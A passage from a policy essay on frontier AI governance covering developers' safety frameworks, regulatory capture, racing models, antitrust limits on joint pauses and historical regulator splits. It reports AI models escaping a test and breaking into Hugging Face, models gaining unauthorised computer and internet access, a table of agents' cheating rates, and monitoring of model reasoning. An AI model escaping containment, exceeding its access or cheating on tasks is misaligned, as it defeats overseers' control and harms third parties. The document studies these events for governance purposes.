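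Even that can be hard to answer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk, without the protections against a misbehaving model that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work alone for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 text, had already found the wording unclear, concluding only that High cyber capability "probably" triggered such protections when OpenAI used a model internally on a large scale. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

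Developers have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's code, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work. According to the new framework, the older one may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025. Separating the two probably makes companies more willing to promise more than the law requires, but regulators may not be able to enforce those extra promises.

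### Stronger protections, weaker promises

If developers' practices were already entrenched, their frameworks would hardly change. In fact the three leading developers revised theirs several times in two years.

| Developer and date | Tightened or added | Loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels; a plan for models that deceive their developers | Some protections may depend on whether other companies adopt them |
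| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on how well safeguards work; research on newer dangers | Persuasion left the framework; no required tests of fine-tuned models; a clause on careless rivals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | First use of its stricter protections, for Claude Opus 4 | Those protections no longer had to stop some employees from stealing the model |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation became a tracked danger; safety reviews for some internal uses | No major change |
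| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a published list of safety goals | No more promise to stop training alone if safeguards fell behind |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Compulsory monitoring of its most capable training runs; stronger safeguards for Astra | None announced |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met these conditions.

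Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024, reasoning that if a rival had already created a danger, its own contribution to that danger would be small. It promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. DeepMind made the slightly different argument that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, securing one model against theft does little good when thieves can take an equally capable one from another company.

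Anthropic made the largest retreat. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to protect against them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The new policy still allowed for a delay if the company thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The earlier change to its security rules came eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would otherwise have had to meet the original rules.

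Outsiders disagreed about whether OpenAI's 2025 revision was an improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use (Fortune, 2025). He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, which no law then required it to do.

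The framework had two danger levels, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified its response to the Critical level. It needed one about 16 months later, in August 2026, when it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for this: an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in July other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

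Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires software that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI applied it to Astra's use of software tools from 7 August and made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

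OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was willing to accept a large burden without a legal requirement, but only after a serious failure. It is less clear who will do the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

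Overall, the companies added tests, reports and protections, but weakened the promises that might have caused them to fall behind their rivals. That looks more like competition than entrenchment, because an entrenched firm would have less reason to watch its rivals.

Public rules have also reversed one of the companies' choices. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Three months later, the EU's code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now covers that risk.

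### Who drafts the codes and standards?

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment, but the developers had better access than most because they attended separate workshops with the experts. Campaign groups criticised this as special treatment, though it would be hard to write a code for a handful of companies without talking to them.

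Between November 2024 and July 2025, the drafts became looser in some ways and stricter in others. The first listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess, but by the third, in March 2025, they only had to consider it. The final version names four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of these matter. The final code also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, which goes beyond what most developers had promised voluntarily.

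The developers' influence is easier to see in the code's structure. Companies that sign must write a safety and security framework, set levels of risk and decide in advance how to respond to each, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had been doing since 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that the companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy. Copying these features meant the drafters didn't have to invent an untested system. It also meant they started by asking how a company should manage its risks, rather than whether someone else should decide if it may train the model at all.

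Industry has a larger role in the technical standards for high-risk uses of AI under the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write them through a joint committee at the Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement of the Act. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten came from civil society. Members usually need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings, so small organisations struggle to take part even when they are allowed to join.

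The number of seats each group held does not show whose views prevailed. A bank that uses AI and a company that sells it both count as industry, though they may want opposite things from a standard. The published standards would be better evidence, but the committee missed its original 2025 deadline. That delay strengthened the case for postponing the high-risk rules, whether or not the committee's members intended it to.

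The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the US government's AI Safety Institute, which signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. AI Now thought the agreements showed that the companies had persuaded the government to follow industry's expertise. The agreements also gave officials access to models, which they had no legal power to demand. Without that access, officials would have depended even more on the companies' word.

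### Who knows enough to object?

Companies now produce most of the leading models and employ many of the researchers who could judge them. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Academic researchers can still study open-weight models, but they cannot study what happens inside a company before it releases a closed one.

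This may affect which dangers researchers study. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. The number of papers on AI safety grew from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025, but only 10 of some 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with the effects of AI on people's thinking and mental health. Documents from seven model developers also contained little about these effects. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest, as one explanation, that academics are "tailing" industry because companies have the money, computing power and talent.

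They offer four other explanations, such as the difficulty of measuring slow psychological harm, and say the whole list is largely their own impression. They found similar trends at a conference known for critical research on technology, which suggests that company influence does not fully explain the trends. A keyword search can also miss papers that use different terms. Still, they show that a subject can get a lot of public attention and very little technical research, which would leave a regulator with few tested methods to require.

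Outside researchers often need a company's permission to examine its models closely. Many developers' terms of service forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and researchers who try may lose access. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others asked companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and lawsuits.

Researchers inside a company have better access but may not be free to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024, complaining of tightening limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He also thought his warnings would be more convincing from outside, because people often dismissed such claims from industry as hype.

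A more serious dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a published letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

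OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Both accounts could be accurate if the researchers broke the policy by sharing something they thought the evaluators needed. A frontier developer needs to keep some information secret, since a leak could help someone steal a model or attack its safeguards. But the same company decides what is confidential, investigates suspected breaches and employs the people who know whether its safety claims are true. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator less than is permitted.

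OpenAI later announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. It gives outsiders much more access than they had a few years ago, though that access still depends on OpenAI's consent.

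### Safety research as an argument against oversight

Developers can also use their safety work to argue that governments should wait. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use AI safety and privacy techniques both to avoid laws and to change them. They build on the law professor Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that companies can reduce the burden of a law in either way. File-sharing software, for example, was an attempt to avoid copyright law, while lobbying is the usual way to change a law.

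Google's comments on the EU's AI Act are an example of avoidance. The company wanted legislators to prioritize techniques that protect personal data, and noted that these would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. The techniques may protect users' privacy well and still make the company harder to inspect.

The argument about changing the law concerns *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary frameworks, but they also describe the science as "nascent". OpenAI gave this in 2023 as a reason for governments to help develop the science, and Amodei gave it in 2024 as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the frameworks look more credible, while the binding rule is still postponed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters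 burn a strip of land in advance so that a larger fire has nothing left to burn.

The two claims are mostly compatible, because an imperfect test may justify extra caution at one company but be poorly suited to a statute that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail, and they do not try to measure how often the argument has changed a legislator's mind.

The policies companies ask for as the science improves are a better guide to their motives. By 2026 Anthropic was calling for mandatory testing, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities evolve. Neither company was still arguing that the science was too immature for any law, although the rules in Anthropic's leaked draft would have been hard to update.

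### When does an inferior practice persist?

The best-known argument that a poor standard can outlast its usefulness is Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard. David, an economic historian, argued that the layout, designed in the 1870s when typewriter keys tended to jam, had survived by accident. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Relearning was expensive, and nobody wanted to switch alone. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, was so much faster that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days of work.

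The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for this was very weak. The Navy's experiments had not compared similar groups fairly, and Dvorak, the Navy's expert on such studies, may have been involved in them. A government study in 1956 found no good reason to switch, though Dvorak's supporters accused its author of bias too. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that a bad outcome counts as harmful lock-in only if somebody knows of a better option that is worth the cost of switching. They expected such cases to be rare, because a company that organised the switch could usually make money from it. For example, if Dvorak's layout had been that good, a typewriter maker could have retrained its customers' typists for free.

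This objection is weaker for safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose better monitoring would cost a company $100 million a year and prevent an average of $500 million a year in harm, $50 million of which would fall on the company. Society would gain $400 million a year, but the company would lose $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to switch. It would have made the same choice on its first day in business, so its past practices don't explain the decision. Many poor safety practices may persist because the developer would bear the expense of improving them while others received much of the benefit. A legal duty or greater liability would fix those practices without anyone having to escape a locked-in standard.

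A closer parallel to the keyboard is the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in words before answering, and developers can check those words for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several companies warned that the industry could lose this ability if it moved to models that reason in numbers people cannot read. Once developers had designed their training methods and products around such models, going back might mean giving up years of improvements, and a company that did so alone would fall behind. No such lock-in has been observed so far.

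Developers have a good answer to the charge that their practices have already stopped changing. They pay for much of the safety research, and rivals and governments have adopted methods they published, including the safety framework. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund grants for independent researchers. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas California took 19 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53.

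Speed helps only if the company wants to improve, since Anthropic narrowed its security rules just as quickly. A law can protect an existing safeguard from that kind of change, but it may also preserve the system in which developers write their own plans and, in most cases, judge their own results. That system has stayed in place since 2023, even as the contents of the frameworks have changed repeatedly. Three American states and the EU have now built laws or codes on it, so replacing it would mean changing all of them. However, Illinois's audits and the EU's outside evaluators show that legislators can change who judges the results without starting again.

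## Would a less concentrated AI industry be safer?

If a few developers have too much influence over the rules that bind them, a government could split them up or help newcomers catch up. But an industry with many leading developers might be more dangerous. A few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can, and a company with a comfortable lead can delay a release without being overtaken. A large company also has more to lose from a disaster, and regulators can watch five companies more closely than fifty.

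### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
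4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ on average. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses ε/n on average. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the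 number of teams. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to a fierce race, where e and μ are both 1, and a mild one, where e is 0.5 and μ is 6.

| Whose capability each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Mild race, 2 teams | Mild race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
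| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. It makes one less likely in the mild race when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Frontier developers are probably closest to the version of the model in which every team knows everyone's capability, since they release models and publish test scores. In that version, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which averages a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. A newcomer makes the race much more dangerous if it draws level with the leader but has no effect if it stays well behind. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

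These results depend on the race having a single finish line. Real developers release new AI models every few months, so one that takes an extra month loses only some sales. Teams in the race model also bear all the harm from a disaster, and precautions only slow them down, so a team with no competitors would be perfectly safe. A real monopolist might still skip expensive monitoring because most of the harm would fall on other people.

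In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This simplification makes a crowded field look safer than it is. In 2026, AI models from several developers gained access to computers they should not have reached, and more developers would mean more places where such an accident could start.

### What competition did to emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. It fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by giving customers the result they want, usually a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010.

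Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this is roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect shrank with each added competitor but continued up to about the sixth.

The researchers looked for signs of cheating because cars might simply be cleaner where garages are plentiful. Organisations that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars from before 2001, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily by wiping stored fault codes, but had almost no effect on newer cars.

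New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones, and in that sense they led this race to the bottom, as Bennett and colleagues say. Each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. But among garages with no competitors nearby, new ones had a pass rate almost a point lower than established ones. By these estimates, new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors nearby, and the average test took place at a garage with fewer than two.

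Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models that similarly linked fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen also belonged to the cartel that limited the size of AdBlue tanks, so it could cheat to beat its rivals and also collude with them.

An emissions garage is more like an AI auditor than a developer, because garages and auditors both depend for business on the people whose products they judge. If evaluators had to compete for business from five developers, they might well become more lenient to win it. For the developers themselves, the study suggests that competition would probably erode precautions customers dislike, such as a model's refusal to do something risky, more than precautions they value, such as protecting their data.

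New York's regulators carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, including at least one at every garage, and revoked 66 licences. A regulator with only five AI companies to watch could do far more than visit once a year. Punishing them would be harder, though. A driver whose garage closes can go to another nearby, but closing a frontier developer would disrupt millions of customers and perhaps the government's own work.

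### Will a developer stop on its own?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, although the racing model suggests that a developer in a close race won't stop alone. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledged that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

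Anthropic did not pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said four days before OpenAI's announcement that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

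OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, but both followed security failures, and OpenAI was still among the leaders in December. The pauses are weak evidence of whether a developer would stop for six months because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an accident. Freedman's explanation is also a reason to want several developers, since a researcher's threat to leave is more effective when there is another laboratory to join.

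Large companies have a financial reason to be careful that small ones lack. Amodei fears that within a year a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth close to $1 trillion could lose most of its value paying for that. A start-up worth $1 billion could lose only $1 billion, however much harm it did, so it has less to gain from preventing the worst accidents. The law professor Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. But a bigger company can also spend more to persuade legislators to limit its liability.

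Large developers also behave very differently from each other. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showing how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 test scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
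| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These companies all have large resources, yet their models' cheating rates range from under 1 per cent to over 60, and Google's models alone span most of that range. Company size therefore can't explain much of the difference, and how a company trains and tests a particular model probably matters more. The results do not show whether smaller developers would do better. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee good security, since OpenAI had the lowest rate and also had the Hugging Face break-in.

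### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Under a joint agreement, no developer would have to stop alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

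In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September, the legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called for faster action. They wanted developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

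Nine days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

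The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. This supports the idea that a few companies can coordinate quickly, since it would be hard to get fifty chief executives to respond in a day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

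Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, the standard example being an agreement among rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement of this kind.

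Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because its risks could be catastrophic and harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

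The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that rivals will do the same. Binding commitments, verification and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

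The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's remark may have been narrower, since ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI could address AI safety alone and did not need an exemption first. Praising a rival's essay also doesn't amount to promising to delay a product.

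AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

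According to a post archived by The Code, Anthropic prefers a kind of pacing that would slow only the best models and leave companies that are catching up unconstrained. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors, but it creates a safety problem. In the racing model, a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks, so the limits would also have to apply to followers once they got close.

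Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not attach names to their answers. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The American carmakers' alleged smog agreement is an example. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to work together than this dispute suggests.

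Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Such a law could bind fifteen developers as well as five. A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many, but this advantage therefore matters most when the government has not acted.

### The case for opening the industry

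Supporters of a more open industry reject the idea that concentration makes AI safe. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories sell chips or computing power and would profit if more companies ran their own models. They are right that outsiders can examine an open model more freely, but its developer can't withdraw it after someone finds a dangerous flaw.

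A wider choice of developers could also limit the damage from a single fault. If most hospitals and banks used one company's model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once. A government can also suspend one developer's model more easily when customers can switch to another.

The best historical evidence on opening a concentrated technology industry comes from AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone service. The government sued in 1949, accusing the company of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its monopoly but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, about 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force.

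Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's patents and comparable ones. A 2017 version of the study found that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17 per cent in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Competing makers of telephone equipment could use the patents too, but they had few customers because AT&T still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary.

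The government went further in 1984 and split off AT&T's local telephone companies. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19 per cent, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. The inventions also became more varied.

Both studies measured innovation, not safety, and more capable AI could carry risks that better telephone switches in the 1950s did not, such as escaping and attacking other companies. If opening the AI industry sped up work on capabilities and safety equally, there would be less time to solve safety problems. The 1956 result also suggests that giving AI start-ups free access to patents or older models would do little to create new frontier developers, because the start-ups would still lack compute.

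### Reducing power without speeding up the race

A government could try to weaken developers' political power without adding companies at the frontier. One option is *interoperability*, which would let customers move their data and software easily from one developer to another. This would reduce a developer's hold on its customers but not its lobbying budget. It could also encourage leniency, because customers who can leave easily may put more pressure on a company to relax its precautions. In New York, owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there were competitors nearby, and competition had no clear effect on inspection pass rates for their cars. Interoperability would be safer if every developer already had to meet the same minimum standard.

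Limits on mergers look more promising, although they conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' advice. In their model of a fierce race, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability, or from 83 to 80 per cent if everyone does. Most of the reduction in risk comes from going down to two teams or one. Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying rises after mergers, so the political harm might start with the first merger. Blocking mergers among the five leading American developers would preserve the disagreements that helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, without adding a competitor to the race.

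Companies can do safety research together without agreeing on when to release products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to collaborate on such research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 already requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government in advance. Unlike the parties to the alleged smog agreement, members of a joint safety project should be free to adopt a new safeguard before the others do and to tell the public that it works.

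A government could also require developers to license their safety methods for free, as AT&T had to license its patents. Companies behind the frontier could then take better precautions without losing as much time. Regulators could require methods that had already been tested, and would depend less on the developers' advice about what is possible.

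## What has kept overseers independent of the firms they oversee?

However many companies build frontier AI, someone has to check their safety claims, and each company would like a lenient checker. Governments have had the same problem with nuclear reactors, oil rigs, aircraft and factories, and have tried several ways to keep the checker from siding with the industry.

Complete independence is too high a standard. Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture is a matter of degree. It is strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. It is weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than nothing, which is a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it. They also ask for better evidence than critics usually give. Someone who alleges capture should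 explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately caused this.

### Separating promotion from safety

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to build up a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how the AEC put promotion first. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race", and one commissioner said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation. The next year the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor within 30 miles of Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to call the reactor safe. Later the AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactor designs to the development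 of a new one.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was under pressure to license plants faster, and it also tried to keep bad test results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had drained the core, without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail.

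This was probably weak capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the AEC's regulators also imposed requirements that the industry opposed. In 1971, for example, the agency proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold.

The AEC had put its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners still ran both regulation and promotion. Congress split the agency by law in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, and a different agency took over promotion (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). President Nixon had asked for the change partly to speed up licensing, so the industry could hope to gain from it too.

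Walker, who was the NRC's own historian, thinks the split made it harder for the wish to develop nuclear power to override safety decisions. That is plausible, but nobody can measure the effect because there was no unsplit agency to compare with the NRC. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. After the accident, the NRC opened an office to study reports of malfunctions and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

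The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had a similar conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. A presidential commission found that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, and that it lacked money, expertise and adequate rules. Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split up. By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

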